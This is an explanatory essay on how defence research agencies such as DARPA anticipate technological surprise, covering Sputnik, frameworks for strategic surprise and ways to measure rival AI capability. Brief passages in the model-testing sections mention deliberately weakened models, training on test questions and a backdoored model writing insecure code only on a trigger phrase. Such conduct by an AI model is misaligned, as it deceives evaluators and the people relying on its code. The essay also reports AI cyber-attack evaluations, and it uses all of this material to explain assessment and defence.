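# AI and Strategic Surprise: How Defence Research Agencies Try to Prevent Rival Breakthroughs and Create Their Own

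## What technological surprise is, and why agencies exist to deal with it

A defence research agency is a government body that funds or performs military research and is separate from the offices that buy equipment. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon founded in 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Such agencies are meant to keep a rival's new technology from catching their country unprepared and to produce technology that surprises rivals. DARPA has funded work on artificial intelligence since the early 1960s. By March 2024, roughly 70% of its programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, according to Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office. He gave the figure at an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington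 think tank, transcribed in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024).

A technological surprise occurs when a country is unprepared for what a technology can do, when it arrives or how someone uses it. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), an expert committee's study of the US Army's research programmes, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. Surprise therefore depends on the observer as much as on the event, and warning does not always prevent it. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday, as Langan Riekhof and Lin recount in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution.

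Defence planners worry most about large general-purpose AI models. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Many researchers believe that larger models trained on more data will become more and more intelligent, an idea Turek called the scaling hypothesis. In March 2024 he did not know where the limit was, and said he had never in his career been less certain about the right technical approach.

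A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only on its developer's terms. The distinction matters for surprise. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model directly, which makes its abilities harder to hide. But the developer cannot recall it, and anyone can adapt it to a purpose the developer never considered.

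### What makes a surprise strategic

Langan Riekhof and Lin reserve the term "strategic technological surprise" for technological developments that unexpectedly overturn the main assumptions behind plans, change a strategically important domain, and so call for a large response. They reached this definition by reviewing past cases, from Pearl Harbor to the Arab Spring, and offer four criteria.

One element of technological surprise is the perpetrator, meaning whoever develops or controls the new capability. A rival's acquisition of a powerful technology can have strategic consequences for the United States even if the United States had it first. Intent matters less here than in a surprise attack, because some technologies change so much that their effects matter more than who made them.

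To count as strategic, a surprise must also catch a decision maker responsible for policy in the area. Surprising the public is not enough, and an event can still qualify if specialists expected it. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 as a strategic surprise because it shocked American policymakers, although it did not shock most AI researchers.

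The development must also be disruptive, with deep and wide effects in at least one domain. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because their mere existence forces other states to rethink their plans and alliances.

The remaining criterion is that the surprise warrants a major response, such as a large shift of money, new institutions or a change of policy. Langan Riekhof and Lin conclude that if the response is part of the definition, leaders partly control whether a surprise is strategic, and calling it so is "a somewhat discretionary decision".

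The size of a government's response is therefore poor evidence of the size of the threat. An official who argues that a surprise demands a large response because it was strategic may be arguing in a circle, since the large response may be why the surprise was called strategic. The criterion of disruption helps somewhat, because it concerns what the technology changed, apart from what leaders did about it. In the first weeks after an event, though, assessments of disruption are mostly forecasts.

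### Four types of surprise

The National Academies committee sorts technological surprises into four types. It took the list from a 2009 symposium report, which had taken it from the Defense Warning Office of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

A major breakthrough in science or engineering is the rarest kind of technological surprise. The committee's example is stealth. In the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA began a highly classified programme to build aircraft that could escape the Soviet Union's increasingly sophisticated radar. It produced the F-117, which played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War, though the committee notes that the programme built on pioneering work by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. In AI, a breakthrough might be a training method that reached frontier performance with a small fraction of the usual data and computing power.

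Surprise can also come from learning that someone has secretly built a technology, even if the technology is not especially new. During the Second World War the British broke the German Enigma cipher with the help of an early computing machine, the Bombe. They used the intelligence sparingly so that the Germans would not suspect, and kept the machine's existence classified until the mid-1970s. A country can evidently be harmed by such a secret for years without knowing it. The AI equivalent would be a government or company training a model and keeping it to itself, so that rivals learn how well it finds software flaws only after someone has used it against them.

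Surprise can also come from speed, when a rival makprogress on a known technology faster than expected. The committee cites British radar in the Battle of Britain. Both sides had radar, but the British sets had greater range and accuracy, which let the Royal Air Force make the most of its limited number of aircraft. Langan Riekhof and Lin give a clearer example, the first Soviet atomic bomb, which was detonated in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. In AI, a rival could cause this kind of surprise by matching a frontier model within months when planners had expected it to take years. The lag is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other matching it.

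The last type comes from a new use of existing technology. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it had organised its tanks into Panzer divisions, with mechanised infantry and air support, and it concentrated them at weak points in the French line. It did not yet have the heavy tanks for which it later became famous. Someone with modest skills could do something comparable with AI by connecting an open-weight model to cheap commercial drones, or by using it to write convincing, individually tailored fraudulent messages to thousands of officers at once.

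The types overlap (stealth was secret as well as new), but they help in deciding which surprises research can prevent. The committee thinks that investment in science and technology is particularly suited to dealing with breakthroughs and unexpected speed. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that a new technology is now less likely to surprise anyone when it emerges, because most innovation happens openly, and that unplanned uses and slow, systemic effects are the greater danger. Their list therefore goes further than the Defense Intelligence Agency's and includes technologies that spread faster than expected, side effects that appear years later, and technologies that combine to do what none could do alone. Both views are judgements rather than counts of cases, but if both are right, research agencies are best equipped against a kind of surprise that is becoming less common, and they need help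 from people who study how others might use existing technology.

### Sputnik and the founding of ARPA

Records from the time show that different things surprised different Americans when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and that some were hardly surprised at all. The standard story of DARPA's origin, that Sputnik took the United States by surprise, leaves out these differences.

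Six days after the Sputnik launch, the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, told President Eisenhower and his advisers that it had not come as a surprise, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). Intelligence agencies had estimated the previous November that the Soviets would be able to orbit a satellite any time after November 1957, so the launch came about a month early. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) found other warnings in the files. In December 1955, analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that this could happen within the year.

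Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's own journal, and Dulles was defending his agency's record, so both accounts come from interested parties. Even so, the dated estimates are hard to dismiss. They gave what intelligence officers call strategic warning, a judgement that a country can or probably will do something within a certain period. They did not give tactical warning, which would have identified the particular day. In a 1958 review, the CIA also acknowledged that it had said the Soviets *could* launch a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they *would*.

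Officials were surprised by what the launch revealed about Soviet rockets. At the same meeting, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department conceded that the Soviets were more advanced in long-range rocketry than the United States had believed. The main clue was the satellite's weight. Sputnik weighed about 180 pounds, while the first American satellite, Explorer 1, weighed 31. At a scientific congress that autumn, a military official said that 18 pounds would mean the Soviets were ahead and that 180 would scare him, according to a magazine report quoted in NASA's history of the period. Eisenhower passed on a Soviet academician's remark that someone in America had misplaced a decimal point, but nobody on the council seemed inclined to dispute Sputnik's weight. Turek said in 2024 that the size of the payload was the surprise, not necessarily the launch itself, because a rocket that could lift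 so much might also carry a nuclear weapon.

The public was shocked that the Soviet Union had been first. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute this shock to a belief that the Soviet Union was "backward". Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, adds that Washington had made things worse for itself by publicising its own planned satellite without preparing anyone for the possibility that it would come second.

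The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. In 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project, which carried better scientific instruments, over an Army proposal to use an existing rocket and launch a year sooner. CIA officials and Nelson Rockefeller, then a presidential assistant, had warned that the first satellite would bring great prestige, but Eisenhower did not think this was a reason to hurry. He wanted to keep the satellite programme from slowing work on missiles, and to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would later allow reconnaissance from space. At a press conference on 9 October he dismissed Sputnik as "one small ball in the air". NASA's history describes his failure to appreciate the psychological side of the launch as his greatest error in the affair.

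Sputnik therefore fits the Hoover definition awkwardly, although Langan Riekhof and Lin use it as an example. They require a surprised decision maker, and Eisenhower, the chief decision maker, was well informed. Congress could count as the surprised decision maker instead, since it controls the money and the CIA had briefed only a few of its senior members. Yet one of the loudest alarms came from Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who declared that the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", a missile that could carry nuclear explosives across oceans. Russell was alarmed even though, as he told a journalist that October, the CIA had kept senior members of Congress completely informed. The episode better supports the discretionary part of the definition, because Eisenhower tried to treat Sputnik as a minor event, and Congress, the press and the public made it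 a major one.

Events over the winter strengthened the alarmists' case. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, with a dog aboard and a payload of more than 1,100 pounds. The first Vanguard launch attempt, on 6 December, was televised, and the rocket exploded on the pad. The Army put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, and on 7 February Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed the directive that established the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA; "Defense" was added to the name later. Turek recalled that the founding memo was a page and a half long. DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first three lines of work as space technology, defence against ballistic missiles, and solid propellants.

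ARPA was one part of a much larger reaction. According to Lehman, the government also moved its scientific advisory committee into the White House, created NASA, paid for a great expansion of scientific education, and raised the National Science Foundation's budget by 271% in one year. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* records that some of ARPA's early space projects soon went to NASA, including the TIROS weather satellite in 1959. ARPA turned to other fields, and in 1962 it opened an information processing office under J.C.R. Licklider. Van Atta's history of the agency treats that office's work, which included the ARPANET computer network, as a revolution in computing.

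The National Academies committee offers a reason to give this work to a separate agency, though the committee was writing about the Army, not ARPA. Large military organisations value predictability. They follow repeatable procedures and plan projects and budgets several years ahead, and the more firmly they hold to those plans, the more a surprise disrupts them. They are well placed to do incremental research, which improves a capability they already have, but they have less reason to pursue transformative research, which would create a new capability or make an old one useless, perhaps one of their own.

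### DARPA's double mission

DARPA describes its mission in terms of surprise, but its formal charter did not always do so. The Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (1995), a directive that the department still certified as current in 2003, defines the agency's primary responsibility as maintaining technological superiority over potential adversaries and does not mention surprise. Superiority and freedom from surprise are different goals, because a country can lead in most fields and still be unprepared for a rival's success in one, as the United States was in 1957. A country can also be behind its rivals and know exactly how far.

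Archived copies of DARPA's public statements show roughly when its stated aims changed. In an October 2004 overview, DARPA promised to maintain military superiority and to prevent technological surprise from harming national security, but did not mention creating surprise. By January 2009, DARPA was saying on its website that its original mission of preventing technological surprise had "evolved" to include creating it for adversaries. In November 2015, DARPA (2015) replaced "technological" with "strategic", referring to early investments that "create or prevent strategic surprise".

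The most recent changes are closer together. A copy of the website from about 26 November 2024 still describes DARPA as creating and preventing "strategic surprise". That same month, a slide by deputy director Rob McHenry in DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) read "Prevent U.S. technological surprise". In a later copy of the website, which lists Stephen Winchell, who became director in May 2025, the mission is only to "create technological surprise", although the text below still promises never again to face a "strategic technical surprise". By 27 July 2026 the mission statement included prevention again and read "create and prevent technological surprise". The copies show roughly when the wording changed, but not why. Since the website and the slide differed in November 2024, a change in wording need not mean a change in policy.

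Accounts of the original mission do not agree either. The 2009 website and Van Atta both describe the early agency as a guard against surprise. In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, his testimony to Congress as DARPA's director, Walker (2018) traced the mission to a commitment by Eisenhower that the United States would be the "initiator" of strategic technological surprise. The minutes of October 1957 show Eisenhower as more reluctant. When one participant, a Mr Larson, urged the council to plan to win the next great breakthroughs, such as a manned satellite or a flight to the moon, Eisenhower replied that the country could not set up a vast programme of research in unknown areas and try to outdo the Russians in each. He may have changed his mind by February, but his objection still applies, since no agency can afford to pursue every possible breakthrough.

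A good argument for having one agency both prevent and create surprise is that an agency trying to create a surprise also learns what a rival could do, and can begin on a defence. The National Academies committee illustrates this with a case from the Second World War. The Germans knew that strips of metal dropped from aircraft could confuse radar, and had tested such a weapon, but they stopped the work for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. The British went ahead with their own version, called chaff, and used it against German radar. Michael Handel, a professor at the US Naval War College, concluded that a country should assume its enemy knows as much as it does, and try to stay a step ahead. However, rivals may reason the same way and treat each other's precautions as threats, which can start an arms race.

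Turek applied both halves of the mission to AI. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told DefenseScoop, for *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023), that such models might help the Pentagon summarise documents, but that DARPA also had to ask about their potential for strategic surprise. According to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024), he said at the CSIS event a year later that AI was such a priority partly because adversaries might also be developing advanced capabilities, and DARPA wanted to prevent an unexpected breakthrough on their side. The agency also aimed to create strategic surprise of its own.

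Two of his examples show how prevention works in practice. An enemy can design a sticker that, when attached to a tank, makes an image-recognition system mistake it for a school bus. A force that relied on such a system would discover the weakness in combat, so DARPA paid researchers to build defences against these attacks and gave the tools to other Pentagon offices. DARPA also began planning a programme to detect manipulated images and video in 2015, partly out of concern about ordinary photo-editing software. Researchers had introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data while another tries to detect it, a year earlier.

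To create surprise, Turek wanted AI that people could sensibly trust with their lives. He did not expect the market to supply it. Companies want many customers quickly, and they can choose uses for which their models are good enough. The Pentagon may have less choice, because an adversary's actions may force it to use AI where a wrong recommendation kills people. It also lacks the companies' access to data and computing power. Turek observed that developers train the leading models on essentially all the data on the internet, and that even the government's large collection of satellite images is hard to compare with that. The frontier models in which DARPA looks for surprises therefore come from firms with little commercial reason to start with the military's hardest problems.

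## Finding out what rivals' AI can do

Chinese companies, like American ones, publish research and release many of their models, so analysts assessing what China's AI can do start with public material and turn to secret sources for what it leaves out. Papers and patents show what researchers are trying, procurement notices show what the armed forces want to buy, and chips and data centres show how much computing power a country has. Analysts can also test the models that companies release.

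### Papers, patents and procurement notices

A research paper can describe a training method months before any product uses it. Papers also show which laboratories work together and sometimes how much data and computing power a model took. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that papers, patents and international commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which ones will matter. They recommend scanning continuously, because people tend to explain away anomalies and to talk mostly to others in their own field.

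Papers do not show what a laboratory keeps secret. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, and several generations of models can appear in that time. Authors can also mislead. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that some supposedly revolutionary results are hype that fails independent testing, while a real breakthrough can at first look like an error. A government could exploit this confusion by encouraging researchers to boast about their work in one field and keep quiet about it in another. The best check is to reproduce the published method. This takes longer than reading the paper, but a result that others can reproduce is much harder to fake.

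Procurement notices reveal more about military intentions. The main public study of Chinese notices is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, with autonomous vehicles the largest group of purchases. It also identified 273 suppliers, only 8% of which appeared on American export-control and sanctions lists.

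Such a study can find suppliers that nobody was watching, but it cannot count secret purchases, and a contract does not show whether the equipment worked. Officials can withdraw notices or word them vaguely, and suppliers have an incentive to describe ordinary software as intelligent. Open-weight models have since created another gap in contract records, because a military unit that downloads a free model may never need to publish a contract.

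### Chips and data centres

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, along with buildings, electricity and cooling for the chips. Analysts can estimate a country's computing power from trade records, company accounts, satellite images and power connections. This gives them a rough upper limit on how large a model the country can train and how many copies it can run. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is easy to conceal because the same chips can be used for online shopping or military planning. A country's import records may also understate a company's computing power, since the company can buy chips through intermediaries or rent them abroad.

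Working out what a rival can do with its computing power is harder. Better software gets more out of the same chips. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability without repeating all the work behind it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for penalties against illicit extraction, and its finding gives no figure for how much of the progress came this way. Even so, analysts who judge a rival by its chips alone will underestimate any developer that relies on distillation.

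### Testing released models

In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests foreign models. Newer documents, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), give its initials as CAISSI.

CAISI's latest broad evaluation of a Chinese model covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for mistakes in the set-up. It had committed in advance to a suite of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. It tested the model on nine of them, in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites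 software in a different programming language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

On the mathematics and science tests, DeepSeek V4 came within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in one mathematics competition both scored 96%. It did much worse on the two non-public tests, scoring 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench and 46% against 79% on the puzzles. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested a gap of about two months.

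To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for comparing students and exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, and reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

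The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model excellent at mathematics but mediocre at hacking. CAISI also weights the five subjects equally, although it ran only one test each in cyber security and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 was weak. Different weights would change the estimated lag.

CAISI's latest evaluation of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is narrower. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. In one test, each model had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

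The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attack. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models' results show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them.

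Testing gives better evidence of ability than papers or chip counts, but developers can distort the results. They can make a model look stronger by publishing only flattering benchmarks or training it on the test questions. They can also weaken it on purpose. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot limited its next model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so tests of the released version may understate what Moonshot could build. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For instance, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a request contains a certain phrase.

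### Secret intelligence

Intelligence services can look for things that no public source contains, such as a company's internal test results or a general's plans for using a model. They recruit human sources, intercept messages and break into computer networks. What they find is often fragmentary, and the few officials allowed to read it cannot always judge its technical content. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept American agencies from sharing information in time. Secrecy also keeps information from scientists. Most AI researchers, for example, cannot read or correct the classified annex to the House committee's report.

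A rival can also feed false information to intelligence services. Russia made its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 look like training exercises. Analysts who know that a rival hides things may also wrongly take a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used such weapons before and had deceived and obstructed inspectors, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out. After invading Iraq, American forces found no such programme.

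### DeepSeek's R1 as a failure of warning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it had trained to reason at length before answering. A newsletter from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, explained how R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks progress in AI.)

Although R1's release shocked American policymakers, much of the evidence had been public. According to the Hoover Institution, R1 had been visible for months in Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity. DeepSeek had released a public preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, followed in December by V3, the model it used to build R1.

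Policymakers had assumed that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. Langan Riekhof and Lin trace the mistake to a belief that better AI always comes from better hardware. American export controls had cut China's access to the most advanced chips, so observers expected Chinese models to perform worse. But DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that exploited the particular features of the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades, but had largely abandoned it as computing power became cheap.

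Langan Riekhof and Lin call this a failure of imagination, because China watchers did not consider that engineers with fewer good chips might work differently. They also blame a lack of engagement, since officials did not talk often enough to researchers in universities and companies, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese AI. Collecting more information would not have fixed either problem.

The evidence that specialists were not surprised is weaker. Langan Riekhof and Lin base their view that R1 did not shock most AI researchers on a discussion among Stanford faculty, which the university published in February 2025, after the release. People often remember having expected an event once it has happened. For Sputnik, there are intelligence estimates dated before the launch. Similar forecasts from late 2024 would be much stronger evidence that specialists expected R1.

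Langan Riekhof and Lin do suggest an exercise that might have helped. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, would give scientists and engineers the rival's constraints and ask them to reach the rival's goal. In 2024, it could have asked an American team to build the best possible reasoning model with only the chips available in China. The exercise fails if the participants don't know the rival well and act as they themselves would, an error that the political scientist Robert Jervis called mirror imaging.

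Measuring how far behind open models were at the end of 2024 would not have given much warning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis and puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December, the widest gap it records. *How far behind are open models?* uses other tests and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, a month later.

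### How to measure a lag

To calculate a lag, an analyst picks a test and a score, finds the date on which each side first released a model that reached the score, and subtracts the earlier date from the later one. If the leader first reached score s on date A(s) and the follower on date B(s), then

lag = B(s) − A(s).

UK AISI, for example, gave models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was four months (The Decoder, 2026). Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, a lag of eight months. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's leading models and compares the two lines, so that one unusual release has less effect on the estimate.

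The lag is measured from the leading company's first model to reach a given score, because the company may later release a cheap model with the same score, and using that model's date would make the lag look shorter. The follower's date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Counting to the later date adds 12 days to a lag of about three months.

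Scores also don't show how long a rival takes to catch up, so analysts need dates as well. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model, but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. Both can be true because the best models had improved in the meantime.

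### Why estimates differ

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They are still a fair guide to the models that Chinese companies release, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found from Artificial Analysis's scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap at six to seven months.

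The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI measured only cyber capabilities, while Raschka used general scores. In May, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January on its own general index, close to Raschka's figure. It found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For cyber alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

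The two estimates also cover different models. When Epoch AI published its cyber figure on 16 October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on its cyber index. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later.

Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the model:

| Tests | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, as interpreted by CAISI | About 2 months |
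| Artificial Analysis's general index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months |
| Cyber tests by UK AISI | 4 to 7 months (a range that also covers GLM-5.2) |
| Nine benchmarks in five subjects, by CAISI | About 8 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models seems to depend a good deal on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and public questions can end up in training data by accident. The private tests may also cover harder subjects, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

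Distillation may widen the gap in hacking. The Decoder suggested that it might explain Kimi K3's poor results at turning flaws into attacks. If so, the reason could be that American companies' safeguards block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers for others to copy.

The figure for the relevant task is more useful to a defence planner than a general average. Even a model that is six months behind can do harm. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, when Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

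### Models that nobody has released

Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI can measure a model that its developer has not released. Their figures give the time between two releases, which can be very different from the time between two achievements. Suppose the American company kept its model private for a period H(US) before releasing it, and the Chinese company kept its own private for H(China). Then

lag in development = lag between releases + H(US) − H(China).

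If a Chinese company releases its model three months after an American company does, the gap between when they finished could be larger or smaller than that. If the American company waited four months to release its finished model and the Chinese company waited one, the Chinese company was six months behind. If the American company waited one month and the Chinese company five, the Chinese company finished a month earlier, although public rankings would show it three months behind.

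The figures also leave out models that a military has adapted for itself, and they do not show how many copies of a model a country can run or how well its forces use them. American officials can ask American companies how long they hold their models back before release, but they would probably need secret intelligence to learn the same about Chinese companies. A company can also change its practice with its next model.

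## Forecasting breakthroughs and deciding which to prepare for

Scientists and intelligence officers warn of far more threats than an agency can prepare for. Most of these threats never materialize, and the few warnings that matter often look much like the rest. An agency needs a way to choose which warnings to act on, and it needs to know how far to trust the forecasts behind them.

### Known and surprising surprises

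The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee of outside experts that advised the Pentagon on science and technology, studied what it called capability surprise. It reviewed past surprises from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite weapon test and concluded that someone had foreseen nearly all of them.

The Board sorted surprises into two groups. For "known" surprises, the evidence is clear and the damage could be catastrophic, but preparing is expensive or goes against an organisation's habits. In 2008 the Board put cyber attacks, attacks on satellites and nuclear attacks in this group. "Surprising" surprises are hard to pick out from hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, and no country can afford to pursue them all.

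The Board found that the main failure in both groups was in deciding which warnings to act on, and how strongly. One of its examples is the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Roosevelt at first spent $6,000 a year studying the matter and, in the Board's account, lost two years before starting what became the Manhattan Project.

The Board's own evidence does not fit this conclusion well, because its table of past surprises gives a lack of imagination as a cause for nine of the 18 entries. Both can be true if specialists foresaw events that senior officials never imagined. But the Board started from events that had happened, and anyone who searches the files after a disaster is likely to find a warning. It did not count the warnings that came to nothing, so it could not show that officials could have identified the right ones at the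 time.

AI belongs in both groups. Hacking by AI models is now a known surprise, since public tests have shown an open-weight model taking over a simulated company network. A secret training method that let a rival overtake the most advanced American AI would be a surprising surprise. In the study's second volume, *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, John and Stein (2010) make much the same point as Langan Riekhof and Lin, that a new technology rarely surprises armed forces merely by existing.

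### From a warning to a decision

The Board proposed five steps for turning many warnings into a decision. Suppose one warning is that a rival may be developing a small AI model that lets cheap drones attack together without radio links, so jamming would not stop them.

The process starts with scanning and sifting, in which analysts look broadly across science and industry. The Board advised them to follow inventive people and the connections among them, because a fixed list of technical fields soon goes out of date. For each topic, analysts put it aside for now, follow commercial progress, do more research, or examine the threat in depth. The Board adapted these four responses from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. If several laboratories with military ties began publishing on drones that coordinate without radio, the analysts might examine the threat in depth.

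In that examination, called capability projection, engineers play the rival and use analysis, simulation or a prototype to find out whether the drones would work. Analysts then carry out a net assessment, which compares the drones with American forces to judge whether the rival could really use them and whether they would make a difference. If existing air defences could cope with the drones, the work can stop there.

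If they could not, an options analysis compares possible responses, such as new weapons, different tactics or an American version of the same drones. The Board wanted people with no stake in the result to run this analysis. The Pentagon commonly let an idea's champion run the comparison, and champions tended to arrange it so their idea won. Finally, senior leaders receive a decision package with a recommendation, the alternatives, and rough costs and schedules. One office has to link the steps and repeat them as new information comes in.

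The Board drew these steps partly from organisations that seemed to manage surprise well, including hedge funds, innovative companies and the British government. This is weak evidence that the steps work, because other organisations may have taken them and failed. Still, the steps separate questions that are easy to confuse, such as whether a technology works in a laboratory and whether it would be useful to a rival's army.

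### What became of the proposed offices

The Board wanted a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office to run the whole process and report its findings to the Secretary of Defense. The office would have had a small permanent staff, experts on rotation and a protected budget, because the Board expected much of the Pentagon to try to marginalise it.

There seems to be no public record that the Pentagon created this office. Kathleen Hicks (2010), then a deputy under secretary, wrote in the policy staff's reply to the study about the new Cyber Command and work to field capabilities faster, but did not mention a warning office. The nearest equivalent is the Strategic Capabilities Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2012 to analyse emerging threats, run red teams and demonstrate disruptive technologies. The National Research Council judged in *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013),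 a study for the Navy, that the office covered some of the early stages of managing surprise. The office still exists. Defense One (2026) reported that a January overhaul aligned it more closely with the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and in August DefenseScoop (2026) listed it with DARPA among six technology hubs that the Pentagon had consolidated.

The Board's proposal for faster fielding did better. In 2008 the Pentagon had between 20 and 40 organisations for buying equipment quickly, and it tended to start another for each new problem. The Board asked for one standing Rapid Capability Fielding Office under the acquisition chief. By April 2010 the Pentagon had a Rapid Fielding Directorate. In *Rapid Fielding* (2010), its director, Earl Wyatt, cited the Board's proposal among the calls for such a body. However, the directorate sat under the head of research, a level lower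 than the Board had wanted. It still appears in a September 2012 staff chart, the Department of Defense's *ASD(R&E) Organization* (2012). Under a Department of Defense directive (2021), a group of senior officials directs the response to urgent needs and to "operational surprise".

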